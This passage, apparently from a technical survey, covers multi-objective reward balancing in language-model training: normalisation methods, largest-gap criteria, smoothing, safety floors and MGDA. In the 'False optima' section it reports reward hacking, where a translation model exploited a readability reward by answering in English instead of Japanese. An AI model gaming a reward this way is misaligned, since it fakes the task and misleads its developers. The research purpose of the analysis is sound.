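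**Choosing the weights outright.** Someone can directly specify how much improvement on one objective equals a given improvement on another. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to modify drug molecules, with a required margin of improvement for each property. The margin is 0.1 for a score of drug-likeness and 1.0 for a measure related to how readily the molecule dissolves in fat. They scale each property by its margin, so those two improvements count the same. A chemist can dispute these margins more easily than a standard deviation. This method also assumes, less visibly, that the units won't change. If a team retrains its harmlessness reward model and the new scores are spread twice as widely, the old weight expresses a different priority.

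The choice between P and Q flips back and forth with the method. The spreads and weights in the last two rows are invented.

| Scale | P's largest gap | Q's largest gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 18 | 15 | Q |
| Range, starting model at (50, 40) | 0.47 | 0.50 | P |
| Range, starting model at (20, 40) | 0.47 | 0.25 | Q |
| Share of the best value | 0.23 | 0.19 | Q |
| Standard deviations of 5 and 10 | 1.8 | 3.0 | P |
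| Weights of 2 and 1 | 18 | 30 | P |

### Estimating the ideal point

The most direct way to find the best attainable value on an objective is to train a model for that objective alone. Ichihara and colleagues did this in an experiment on translation into Japanese for one of two rewards, BLEURT, a learned score for how well a translation matches a reference. Training on BLEURT alone reached 0.70 and training on both rewards reached 0.69, so the gap was 0.01. *Multi-condition multi-objective optimization using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) lists as one of the method's difficulties that every objective needs its own optimisation before the main one can start. For language models, each single-objective model should also train under the same KL penalty as the candidates, because a model with more freedom to leave the reference policy would set a benchmark that no candidate could meet. Qiu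 and colleagues avoid separate runs by training one auxiliary policy per objective alongside the main policy.

A cheaper estimate is the best value seen so far. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, recorded the best value on each objective during learning and added a small constant $\tau$:

$$z_i = f_i^{\text{best so far}} + \tau.$$

They used $\tau = 4$ for Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine problem, and $\tau = 1$ for a problem in which a car must escape from a valley. They found these values by search, though the results were not very sensitive to them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) does the same with a constant of 0.5.

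Running estimates are least reliable at the start. An objective that is slow to learn has a low best value early on, so its gap looks small. Training can then neglect it, which keeps the best value low. Pang, Ishibuchi and Shang (2020), in *Algorithm Configurations of MOEA/D with an Unbounded External Archive*, studied a remedy for evolutionary algorithms, which improve a whole population of solutions at once. The target starts well beyond the best values seen so far and moves towards them during the search. They tried 25 combinations of starting and final targets on eight test problems. When they chose solutions only from the final population, ending with the target at the estimated ideal point was best in almost all cases. When they could choose from every solution the search had examined, many combinations did well. Keeping the target at the estimated worst values throughout worked badly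 in both settings.

The third option is a fixed target that no policy can reach. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) rescales each return to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values seen during training, and sets every target to the same number $\zeta > 1$. When the weights are equal, raising $\zeta$ adds the same amount to every weighted gap and so doesn't change which solution is best, but the choice of $\zeta$ matters a great deal when they are unequal. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness 0.4. At a target of 1.1, a policy with the best possible helpfulness and the worst possible harmlessness has weighted gaps of 0.06 and 0.44, so the harmlessness gap determines its score. At a target of 3, both gaps are 1.2. Above 3, helpfulness has the larger weighted gap for every policy,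 and the rule ignores harmlessness. The target should therefore be only slightly above 1.

### When one optimum is wrong

This example again uses models A at (90, 50) and C at (50, 90), all their mixtures, and equal weights. The true ideal point is (90, 90) and the right choice is (70, 70). The table shows what happens if the team has the correct ideal value for harmlessness but the wrong one for helpfulness.

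| Assumed best helpfulness | Chosen scores | Apparent largest gap | True largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | (65, 75) | 15 | 25 |
| 90 | (70, 70) | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | (75, 65) | 25 | 25 |
| 130 | (90, 50) | 40 | 40 |

On this front, an error in the estimated helpfulness optimum shifts the chosen point by half as much. An estimate that is 10 points too high raises helpfulness by 5 points and lowers harmlessness, and one that is 40 points too high selects A. An estimate that is too low does the opposite, and also makes the result look better than it is. If the team assumed an optimum of 80, it would report a largest gap of 15 when the real one is 25. Errors of the same size on both objectives cancel if the weights are equal.

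A benchmark taken from a training run is more likely to be underestimated than overestimated, because the run can stop before it reaches the optimum. The objective that is hardest to train for then gets the least protection.

An underestimate does more damage if the formula uses the absolute distance $|f_i(x) - z_i|$, as Van Moffaert and colleagues write it. If the team assumes that the best value on both objectives is 60, the mixture at (70, 70) has a distance of 10 and a dominated model at (60, 60) has a distance of 0, so the dominated model wins. A running best value prevents this because it rises as soon as a solution exceeds it.

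### False optima

A specialist can also reach a high score by exploiting a flaw in its reward model, and its score is then a benchmark for behaviour nobody wants. Ichihara and colleagues give an example of such a flaw, although their model was trained on two rewards together. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into readable Japanese, using BLEURT and a readability score that is lower for difficult Japanese words. The model learned to avoid such words by writing in English. One such output scored 0.99 for readability, while a real Japanese translation of the same passage scored 0.40. A model trained for readability alone would have had even less incentive to write in Japanese.

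On the full test set, this model averaged 0.60 on BLEURT and 0.90 on readability. A second model, produced by the method described below, averaged 0.66 and 0.69. If a team took 0.66 and 0.90 as the ideal point, the first model's largest gap would be 0.06 and the second's 0.21. Minimising the largest gap on raw scores would therefore select the first model, which had stopped translating. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred the first model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the second.

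The exploit affects training as well as the final choice of policy. Every policy that doesn't use the exploit has a large gap on the flawed objective, so the criterion focuses training there, and copying the exploit is the quickest way to narrow the gap. In effect, the most exploitable reward model gets the highest priority. A weighted sum also rewards the exploit, but the weight on the flawed objective doesn't increase when a specialist finds the exploit.

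If the flaw is known, the developer can repair the reward. In the English-to-Chinese version of the experiment, 68.7% of one Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. A heavy penalty for such outputs cut the figure to 1.2% and raised the model's win rate over the untrained model from 33.2% to 71.5%. For unknown flaws, it is sensible to have people or a separate judge read the specialist's responses, and to take the benchmark from the best checkpoint that passes. The KL penalty on the specialist also helps.

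### Normalising each reward in language model training

The English "translations" came from training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and then normalise the total.

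Ichihara and colleagues prove that this lets the reward with the highest variance dominate. For uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training hardly notices the first. Their alternative, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward before adding:

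$$A(y) = \sum_i \frac{r_i(y) - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}.$$

Both correlations are then 0.71. On Sarashina, a Japanese model, GRPO raised average readability from 0.70 to 0.86 but lowered BLEURT from 0.66 to 0.62. MO-GRPO raised readability to 0.76 and BLEURT to 0.69. Fixed means and standard deviations from an older dataset worked nearly as well, which suggests that using a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group.

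A test on general instructions is harder to interpret. It combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO improved the first at the expense of the second, while MO-GRPO barely changed Qwen's scores, which went from 5.55 to 5.51 on the first and from 0.42 to 0.44 on the second. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best behaviour when two important rewards conflict, but it also means the training achieved very little. If two rewards are perfectly opposed within a group, their standardised values add up to zero for every response, so the model has nothing to learn from. Ichihara and colleagues also acknowledge that equal influence can be wrong when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

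Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached almost the same formula in *GDPO* while working on a different problem. Suppose a model writes two responses, and each is scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better response satisfies both rewards in the second case. GDPO standardises each reward separately, which doubles the advantages in the second case, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to call software tools, its average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its formatting was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a small DeepSeek model scored 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mostly avoided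 the loss of accuracy that came with GRPO. Training with GDPO also shortened the model's answers, reducing the share over 4,000 tokens from 91.5% to 6.5%.

The weights were hard to use even with normalised rewards. The length limit was much easier to meet than the mathematics problems were to solve, and the models learned to meet it within about 100 steps. With a larger DeepSeek model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Changing the weights had more predictable effects once Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, this new rule raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

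Liang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, compared GDPO with plain GRPO on science questions. GDPO's overall score was higher on one model (45.0 against 41.4), nearly equal on a second (63.3 against 63.2) and lower on a third (68.0 against 68.7). They describe GDPO as implicit weighting, which is fair because dividing by the standard deviation is a way of choosing weights.

MO-GRPO and GDPO both add up the standardised rewards, so a gain on one objective can offset a loss on another, as in any weighted sum, and neither method minimises the largest gap. They also measure each response relative to the group's average, which changes with the policy. If harmlessness is almost at its ceiling and helpfulness is far below its own, both objectives keep the same influence, whereas minimising the largest gap would prioritise helpfulness.

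Gao and colleagues changed the adding step. They standardised each property's score $A_p$ as in GDPO and then combined the results with

$$A = -\log \sum_p e^{-A_p},$$

which depends mostly on the lowest of them. In their drug-design task, the starting model improved the required properties without spoiling the others in 33.7% of cases. Training with a plain average of the standardised scores cut this to 9.5%, and the new formula raised it to 37.3%. The success measure requires every property to be acceptable at once, so it favours a rule that attends to the worst one. The formula is still closer to maximin than to the largest-gap criterion, because it starts from the group's average and makes no reference to the best attainable value.

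## How is the largest gap minimised during training?

Once a team has fixed the scales and the ideal point, the largest weighted gap is a single number that can serve as the loss for gradient descent. At each step, training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the neural network's parameters a small distance the opposite way. Using the maximum as the loss causes two problems. Only the objective with the largest weighted gap affects the maximum, so only that objective supplies a gradient. And where two objectives tie for the largest gap, the maximum has a kink and therefore no gradient. Ties matter because the weighted gaps are usually all equal at the optimum, so training moves towards a tie.

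In mixtures of A and C where A has probability $p$, the gaps are $40(1-p)$ and $40p$, and the largest gap is minimised at $p = 0.5$. Its slope is −40 when $p$ is below 0.5 and +40 when $p$ is above. Near the minimum of a smooth loss, the slope shrinks, so the steps get shorter, but here the size of the slope stays at 40. With a step size of 0.01, each step moves $p$ by 0.4, so training that starts at $p = 0.2$ alternates between 0.2 and 0.6, and the largest gap alternates between 32 and 24. With a step size of 0.001, $p$ reaches 0.48 and then alternates between 0.48 and 0.52.

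### Updating on the worst objective

The simplest method accepts the kink and shrinks the steps. Each update has four parts:

1. Compute every weighted gap.
2. Find the largest.
3. Compute the gradient of that gap alone, multiplied by its weight.
4. Move the parameters a small distance against it.

This is the subgradient method, named after the generalisation of a gradient to functions with kinks. Each update needs the gradient of only one objective, but the method converges slowly. For convex objectives, Lin and colleagues give the standard result that it takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for a smooth function. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many steps, compared with ten times as many for a smooth function.

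In a neural network, all the objectives share the same parameters, so a step based only on the worst objective can damage the others. Lin and colleagues tested the method on NYUv2, a set of indoor images with three tasks: labelling objects, estimating depth and estimating the orientation of surfaces. The shared model trained this way did 5.7% worse on average than three separate models, while a shared model trained on the plain sum of the losses did 0.9% better.

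The method can work well on small problems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning*, ran it with ten different weightings on a standard test problem whose front dents inwards. It found the intended point on the front for each weighting, whereas the weighted sum found only the two ends. The oscillation became a serious problem when they applied the method to image classifiers.

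### Putting a ceiling on the gaps

The kink disappears if the ceiling on the gaps becomes a variable in its own right:

$$\min_{x,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i\, g_i(x) \le t \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The smallest $t$ that no weighted gap exceeds is equal to the largest weighted gap, so this problem has the same solution as the original. For A and C, the constraints are $40(1-p) \le t$ and $40p \le t$. Adding them gives $40 \le 2t$, so $t$ is at least 20, and $p = 0.5$ achieves that. When the options are mixtures of a short list of trained policies, every gap is linear in the mixing probabilities, so a linear-programming solver finds the exact answer without oscillation.

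Training a network from scratch this way is harder. The gaps are complicated functions of the parameters, and the developer can only estimate them from samples, so a solver cannot check exactly whether a constraint holds. A common way round this is to attach a price $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier, and charge for violations:

$$t + \sum_i \lambda_i \big(w_i g_i(x) - t\big) \;=\; \Big(1 - \sum_i \lambda_i\Big)\, t + \sum_i \lambda_i w_i g_i(x).$$

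The multipliers must add up to 1, because otherwise changing $t$ could push this expression down without limit. The $t$ terms then cancel, leaving a weighted sum of gaps whose weights are unknown. This is the game between policy and weights described in the comparison with weighted sums.

### Playing the game

That earlier argument used the game to prove that a good set of weights exists. Training can also play it, one round at a time. In each round the model takes a gradient step on the current weighted sum,

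$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_i \lambda_i w_i \nabla g_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\eta_\theta$ is a step size, and the weights grow in proportion to the exponential of each gap:

$$\lambda_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\lambda_i \, e^{\eta\, w_i g_i(\theta)}}{\sum_j \lambda_j \, e^{\eta\, w_j g_j(\theta)}}.$$

Suppose the helpfulness gap is 22 and the harmlessness gap is 10, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, equal starting values of $\lambda$ and $\eta = 0.05$. After one round the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. If the gaps stay the same, the weights are 0.86 and 0.14 after three rounds. Every objective keeps some influence, so the update no longer switches abruptly from one to another. The weights also depend on past gaps. If the two gaps now swapped, helpfulness would still have a weight of 0.77 after the next round, and the weights would take three rounds to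 become equal again. This steadies training, but the weights can lag behind changes in the model. Setting $\eta$ to zero keeps the weights at their starting values and gives an ordinary weighted sum.

Liu and colleagues call this approach OMD-TCH, after online mirror descent, the family of algorithms that both updates belong to. They use losses instead of gaps, which amounts to setting the ideal point at zero loss on every objective. A noisy objective that no model can fit would therefore look neglected, as it does in worst-case training on raw losses. Estimating the gaps is also risky. Liu and colleagues tried an existing game method that estimates each objective's excess loss, but it failed to find the intended points on the dented front, and they suspect that its estimates were inaccurate.

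The model and the objective weights don't have to converge during training, since the model can keep circling the solution as the weights adjust. The convergence guarantee therefore applies to the average of the model's parameters over all rounds. Early rounds make this average worse, so the adaptive version, AdaOMD-TCH, drops any model that another model in the run dominates. Each model starts with one unit of weight in the average, and a dropped model's weight goes to the models that dominate it. The guarantee still holds because those models are at least as good on every objective.

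For convex losses, Liu and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds with $m$ objectives, the largest weighted loss exceeds the lowest attainable value by a term of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{T}},$$

plus terms of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ that do not depend on the number of objectives. Going from 10 objectives to 1,000 multiplies the first term by only 1.7. If the weights move by ordinary projected gradient steps instead of multiplicative ones, the term is of order $\sqrt{m/T}$, and the same change multiplies it by 10. Earlier analyses of multiplicative weights had given $m\sqrt{\log m / T}$. Part of that improvement comes from using more data, because the earlier methods sampled one objective per round while this one samples all of them. If one counts samples instead of rounds, the gain is a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, not $m$.

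The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex and whose parameters generally cannot be averaged safely. Liu and colleagues still tested the method on them in federated learning, where several clients train a shared model without pooling their data, and treated each client's loss as one objective. With ten clients holding differently rotated images, the adaptive average raised mean accuracy from 59.3% to 65.9% and lowered the worst client's loss from 1.25 to 1.16, although accuracy became slightly less even across clients. With two clients and three weightings, the plain average covered the trade-offs best, with a hypervolume measured on accuracy of 0.168, compared with 0.159 for the adaptive average, 0.156 for the weighted sum and 0.125 for the subgradient method. The two-client results come from the version with projected gradient steps, so they are not direct evidence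 for multiplicative weights.

### Smoothing the maximum

The smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation of Lin and colleagues, which some of the earlier experiments used, removes the kink:

$$S_\mu(x) = \mu \log \sum_{i=1}^m \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_i\, g_i(x)}{\mu}\Big).$$

The number $\mu > 0$ sets the amount of smoothing. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most $m$ times as large, so

$$\max_i w_i g_i(x) \;\le\; S_\mu(x) \;\le\; \max_i w_i g_i(x) + \mu \log m.$$

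It follows that the solution with the smallest $S_\mu$ has a largest weighted gap at most $\mu \log m$ above the best possible. The gradient of $S_\mu$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the weighted gaps, and each one's share is proportional to $\exp(w_i g_i/\mu)$. With gaps of 22 and 10 and unit weights:

| $\mu$ | Share of the larger gap | Share of the smaller gap | $S_\mu$ | Bound on $S_\mu$ |
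|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 22.0 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 22.4 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

At $\mu = 1$ this is almost the subgradient method. At $\mu = 50$ it is close to a plain sum. The value of 51.0 looks odd for gaps of 22 and 10, but most of it is the constant $\mu \log 2$, which has no effect on the choice of solution. Subtracting it leaves 16.4, just above the average gap of 16. (Since $\mu$ has the same units as the gaps, dividing all the scores by 100 without changing $\mu$ would also turn the rule into something close to a sum.)

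Too much smoothing makes the rule miss solutions that a weighted sum also misses. With equal unit weights and mixtures ruled out, the smoothed rule selects B from A, B and C as long as $\mu$ is below about 99. Above that, it selects A or C, as a weighted sum would. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, there is a threshold for $\mu$ below which suitable weights can reach every Pareto optimal solution. If the front is convex, this holds for any $\mu$.

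Smoothing also breaks the tie between models B and E, whose gaps were (22, 22) and (22, 15). At $\mu = 5$ their smoothed values are 25.5 and 23.1, so E is preferred. With positive weights, improving any objective without worsening another lowers $S_\mu$, so its minimiser is Pareto optimal, not just weakly so.

For convex objectives, minimising $S_\mu$ gets within $\epsilon$ of the original optimum in on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps, if $\mu$ suits the target accuracy. The guarantee is weaker for a network with non-convex losses. If training reaches a point where the gradient of $S_\mu$ is zero, some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is also zero there. This condition, called Pareto stationarity, is necessary for Pareto optimality but doesn't ensure it. A small $\mu$ keeps the approximation close but makes the function curve more sharply, which requires smaller steps. Lin and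 colleagues tried lowering $\mu$ gradually during training and saw no clear benefit, so they kept it fixed.

Their experiments give the average improvement over training a separate model for each task:

| Dataset | Tasks | Plain sum | Subgradient method | Smoothed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | 3 | +0.9% | −5.7% | +8.5% |
| Office-31 | 3 | −0.6% | −0.7% | +1.5% |
| QM9 | 11 | −146% | −252% | −58% |

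Smoothing the same underlying criterion made a large difference without increasing running time. On QM9, a dataset of molecules, a competing method that balances the tasks' gradients did equally well but took 4.6 times as long. However, an average is poorly suited to judging a rule designed for the worst objective, and on NYUv2 it hides an uneven result. The smoothed maximum cut the absolute depth error by 26% compared with the separate models, but it did worse on surface orientation, where 24.8% of its predictions fell within 11.25 degrees of the truth, compared with 30.1% for the separate models.

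Lin and colleagues also trained models that take the weights as an input and return the matching solution. On six artificial problems and five from engineering, the smoothed maximum beat the unsmoothed version on all eleven and came closest to the true front on ten. No single value of $\mu$ was best on every problem, and on a rocket-injector design the largest value tested did worse than no smoothing.

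Smoothing and the game are close relatives. Smoothing computes the shares from the current gaps alone, while the game's multiplicative weights depend on all the gaps so far. Liu and colleagues compared the two on the ten clients with rotated images:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst client's loss | Unevenness of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed maximum | 66.3% | 1.219 | 5.00 |
| Smoothed maximum with momentum | 66.4% | 1.205 | 4.89 |
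| AdaOMD-TCH, multiplicative weights | 65.9% | 1.156 | 3.69 |

Momentum also carries the smoothed shares over from earlier steps, and it moved the results slightly towards those of the game. In another test, where each client had only five of the ten image classes, the smoothed maximum had the lower worst-client loss (1.622 against 1.662). The smoothed version is easier for most teams to start with because it changes only the loss function and doesn't require averaging models.

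### Averages and individual responses

One shortcut in reinforcement learning is to score each response by its largest gap, then use an ordinary algorithm to minimise the average. As the coin flip between A and C showed, this suits a developer who cares about the largest gap in each response, but not one who wants the largest gap to be small once each objective's scores are averaged across responses.

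Suppose a model can give two responses to a prompt. The first has gaps of 0 on helpfulness and 30 on harmlessness, and the second has gaps of 20 and 0. Their largest gaps are 30 and 20, so the shortcut trains the model to always give the second response, which leaves an average helpfulness gap of 20. A policy that gives the first response 40% of the time has an average gap of 12 on each objective. The shortcut would push training away from this policy because it averages the largest gap of each response, which gives $0.4 \times 30 + 0.6 \times 20 = 24$, compared with 20 for always giving the second response.

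The average of the largest gaps is never smaller than the largest average gap, so the shortcut at least minimises an upper bound on the largest average gap. The two are equal only when the same objective has the largest gap, or ties for it, in every response.

To optimise the averages, a developer has to compute them first and then derive the weights from them. Kubo and colleagues do this with smoothed shares. At each iteration, they estimate the policy's average returns, compute the weights from those averages, and use the weights to take a weighted sum of each action's rewards. They then improve the policy on this combined reward and repeat.

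In the two-response example, the weights that solve the unsmoothed problem are 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness. Both responses then have a weighted gap of 12, so the combined reward favours neither. If the model starts giving the first response too often, the harmlessness gap grows, its weight rises, and the combined reward favours the second response. For any other fixed weights, the best policy is to give one response every time, so a model that reacted too strongly to changes in the weights would swing between the two. Kubo and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. They prove that, in small problems with known dynamics, the error falls at a rate of $1/k$ after $k$ iterations. Their neural-network version follows the theory only loosely, because it computes the weights from estimated values at each state instead of the overall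 average.

Small batches can reintroduce the shortcut without the developer noticing. If a developer samples two responses at a time from the 40% policy, averages each objective's gap over the two and takes the larger average, the result is 19.2 on average, although the true value is 12. With one response per batch, the result averages 24, the same as with the shortcut. A running average over many batches reduces this bias but makes the weights somewhat outdated.

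The best attainable values are also unknown, so the algorithm of Qiu and colleagues learns them alongside the policy. It needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the largest gap within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. In a second version, the learner explores once without any weights and can then use the same data to compute policies for as many weightings as needed.

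### Smoothing that adapts to conflict

A fixed $\mu$ is awkward in reinforcement learning because the gaps change size as the policy improves. Murillo-González and colleagues adjust it during training in a method for robots called PASTA. A schedule lowers $\mu$ steadily, so that the smoothed rule comes closer to the true maximum. Meanwhile a controller measures the conflict ratio $\kappa$, the share of pairs of objectives whose gradients point in opposing directions. If $\kappa$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the controller raises the target for $\mu$ above the scheduled value:

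$$\mu^* = \mu_{\text{base}} + \frac{\kappa - \tau}{1 - \tau}\,(\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{base}}).$$

With the threshold set at 0.4, a conflict ratio of 0.7 puts the target halfway between the schedule and the maximum. At each update, $\mu$ moves only 5% of the way towards the target. PASTA also edits the gradients. When one objective's gradient opposes another's, PASTA removes the opposing part before adding the gradients up.

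The main test used a wheeled robot that had to find scattered objects, explore the area and limit its own exposure. Over eight weightings, PASTA reached an average hypervolume of 0.291. The best fixed smoothing reached 0.200, the weighted sum 0.199 and the unsmoothed maximum 0.122.

Most of that advantage seems to come from editing the gradients rather than adapting $\mu$. Without the editing, PASTA's hypervolume fell to 0.187, below the weighted sum. It was 0.295 without the conflict signal and 0.290 with $\mu$ fixed at 5, so neither change noticeably affected the average. Murillo-González and colleagues argue that the adaptive version is more consistent across weightings, but it won on only one more of the eight weightings than the version without the conflict signal (50% against 37.5%).

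The design helps explain these results. The paper describes a policy update that adds the edited gradients with equal weight. The smoothed shares affect only the training of the critic, the part of the system that predicts future rewards. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether minimising the largest gap produces better policies.

### Learning under safety constraints

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) adds hard limits, such as a maximum amount of wear on a robot, to the smoothed criterion. It measures each gap from the best value that any safe policy can attain, which applies the earlier advice to take benchmarks only from models that meet a floor.

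The learner has to explore without knowing which policies are safe. The algorithm, CSTRL, starts from one policy that the developer already knows to be strictly within the cost limits. In each episode it runs a main policy, plus one auxiliary policy per objective to estimate the best value that objective can safely reach. It estimates rewards optimistically, to encourage exploration, and costs pessimistically. If a new policy might cost too much, the algorithm decides at random before the episode whether to run the known safe policy instead, with the probability set to keep the expected cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy costs 2 and the new policy could cost up to 12. Running the safe policy 20% of the time keeps the expected cost to at most $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 12 = 10$.

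Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs stays within the limits, and that its error on the smoothed criterion falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Part of the error grows with the inverse square of the safe policy's margin, so halving the margin can make that part four times as large. The algorithm outputs a single policy, whereas Qiu and colleagues' method returns a random choice among all the policies from training. If the developer doesn't know a safe policy, a modified version of the algorithm first finds one, and the total violation stays below a constant however long training runs.

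These theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions. The limits apply to expected costs. In the example, the coin selects the riskier policy in 80% of episodes, and any of those episodes could cost 12 or more.

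## How do other ways of balancing helpfulness and harmlessness compare?

A developer can also replace the largest-gap criterion with a hard limit, as in safe reinforcement learning, by setting a minimum for harmlessness and making the model as helpful as possible without going below it. Other researchers look for training steps that improve both objectives, train several models and let the user choose, or multiply the two scores. These rules often lead to different choices among models A, B and C, which scored (90, 50), (68, 68) and (50, 90) on helpfulness and harmlessness.

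### A floor on harmlessness

With a floor $b$ on harmlessness, the rule is

$$\max_x \; f_1(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_2(x) \ge b.$$

A floor of 60 excludes A, and B wins because it is more helpful than C. A floor of 45 excludes nothing, so A wins. Any floor above 50, up to and including 68, selects B, which no weighted sum can do.

A floor on harmlessness suits harms that no gain in helpfulness can justify, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. A weighted sum allows such a harm if the gain elsewhere is large enough. The largest-gap criterion can allow it too. In the earlier example with mixtures, raising the helpfulness benchmark from 90 to 130 changed the choice from (70, 70) to A. A harmlessness floor of 60 excludes A whatever the benchmark is.

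The rule doesn't specify where to set the floor, and a small change can matter a lot. Raising it from 68 to 69 replaces B with C and lowers helpfulness by 18 points. Harmlessness above the floor also doesn't count under this rule. At a floor of 60, a model that scored 69 on helpfulness and 60 on harmlessness would be chosen over B, for one more point of helpfulness and eight fewer of harmlessness. If the team can mix A and C, a floor of 70 gives (70, 70), the same result as the largest-gap criterion, but the team would have to know the shape of the front to pick 70.

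Dai and colleagues brought the rule to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF, which uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, called the cost. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write Safe RLHF's goal as maximising the helpfulness reward minus the KL penalty, while keeping the cost of every response at zero or below. Training enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on violations described earlier, which falls while the cost is below the limit.

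Li and colleagues reran Safe RLHF on Mistral-7B, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for the two objectives. Helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but harmlessness (the cost model's score with its sign reversed) only rose from 1.78 to 1.83. They suspect that the starting model was already close to meeting the limit on harm, so the penalty weight fell quickly. This fits the figures, since average harmlessness was above zero from the start. But 32% of the responses were still harmful after training, although the formula allows none, because a single penalty weight can only control the average.

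The position of the floor doesn't fully explain Safe RLHF's result, because Li and colleagues' own method met the same average limit and scored higher on both objectives. This run of Safe RLHF therefore fell short even by its own standard, which is to be as helpful as possible within that limit. However, the comparison comes from a team with a competing method.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) introduces MOPO, a method that applies floors without training reward models. MOPO learns from pairs of responses with a separate preference label for each objective. It maximises the probability that people prefer the model's responses on a primary objective, and sets a floor for that probability on each of the others. Estimates from a finite dataset can be too high, so MOPO applies the floors to deliberately pessimistic estimates. It then calculates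 how many times as often the best policy would give each response as the reference policy does, and uses these ratios as weights when training the model to imitate the responses.

Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that the right floors are unknown in practice. MOPO therefore resets each floor at regular intervals to a fraction of the score a recent version of the model achieved. If the fraction is 0.9 and the model scores 0.60 on harmlessness, the next floor is 0.54. If the model then drops to 0.54, the following floor is about 0.49. Because the floor can fall as the model gets worse, it may help training but can't serve as a safety standard.

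On phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, MOPO's normalised rewards were 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. Models trained for one reward each reached 0.76, 0.53 and 0.42 on their own objectives, so MOPO's largest gap was 0.37, on helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context, which puts the desired reward levels in the prompt, came second with a largest gap of 0.58, although it scored slightly higher than MOPO on harmlessness (0.20). The averages have no error bars, but a difference of 0.21 in the largest gap is substantial on this scale.

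### Steps that improve both objectives

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, applies a worst-case rule to each training step. It looks for a small change to the parameters that improves every objective. Among changes of limited size, it picks the direction whose smallest improvement is largest:

$$\max_{\|d\| \le 1} \; \min_i \; \nabla f_i(\theta)^{\top} d.$$

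Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. Adding the gradients gives (3, 2). A small step in that direction raises the helpfulness score at a rate of $4 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = 14$ but lowers the harmlessness score at a rate of 1. MGDA instead uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients as its direction. Here the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, which give (0, 1), and a step in that direction raises both scores at a rate of 1.

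The formula resembles the largest-gap criterion, but it compares improvements within one step rather than how far each score is from its best attainable value. Training stops at any point where no step would improve every score.

### A Pareto optimal model can still be unbalanced

A, B and C are all Pareto optimal when mixtures are ruled out. A method that only looks for shared improvements can stop at any of the three, so its result depends on where training starts.

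Li and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, MGDA improves all the objectives at the same rate as long as each has some weight. Suppose again that the team can mix A and C, and that training can improve both objectives equally until it reaches the front. A model that starts at (50, 50) then ends at (70, 70), and one that starts at (60, 20) ends at A. Both end points are Pareto optimal, but A's largest gap of 40 is twice the lowest possible.

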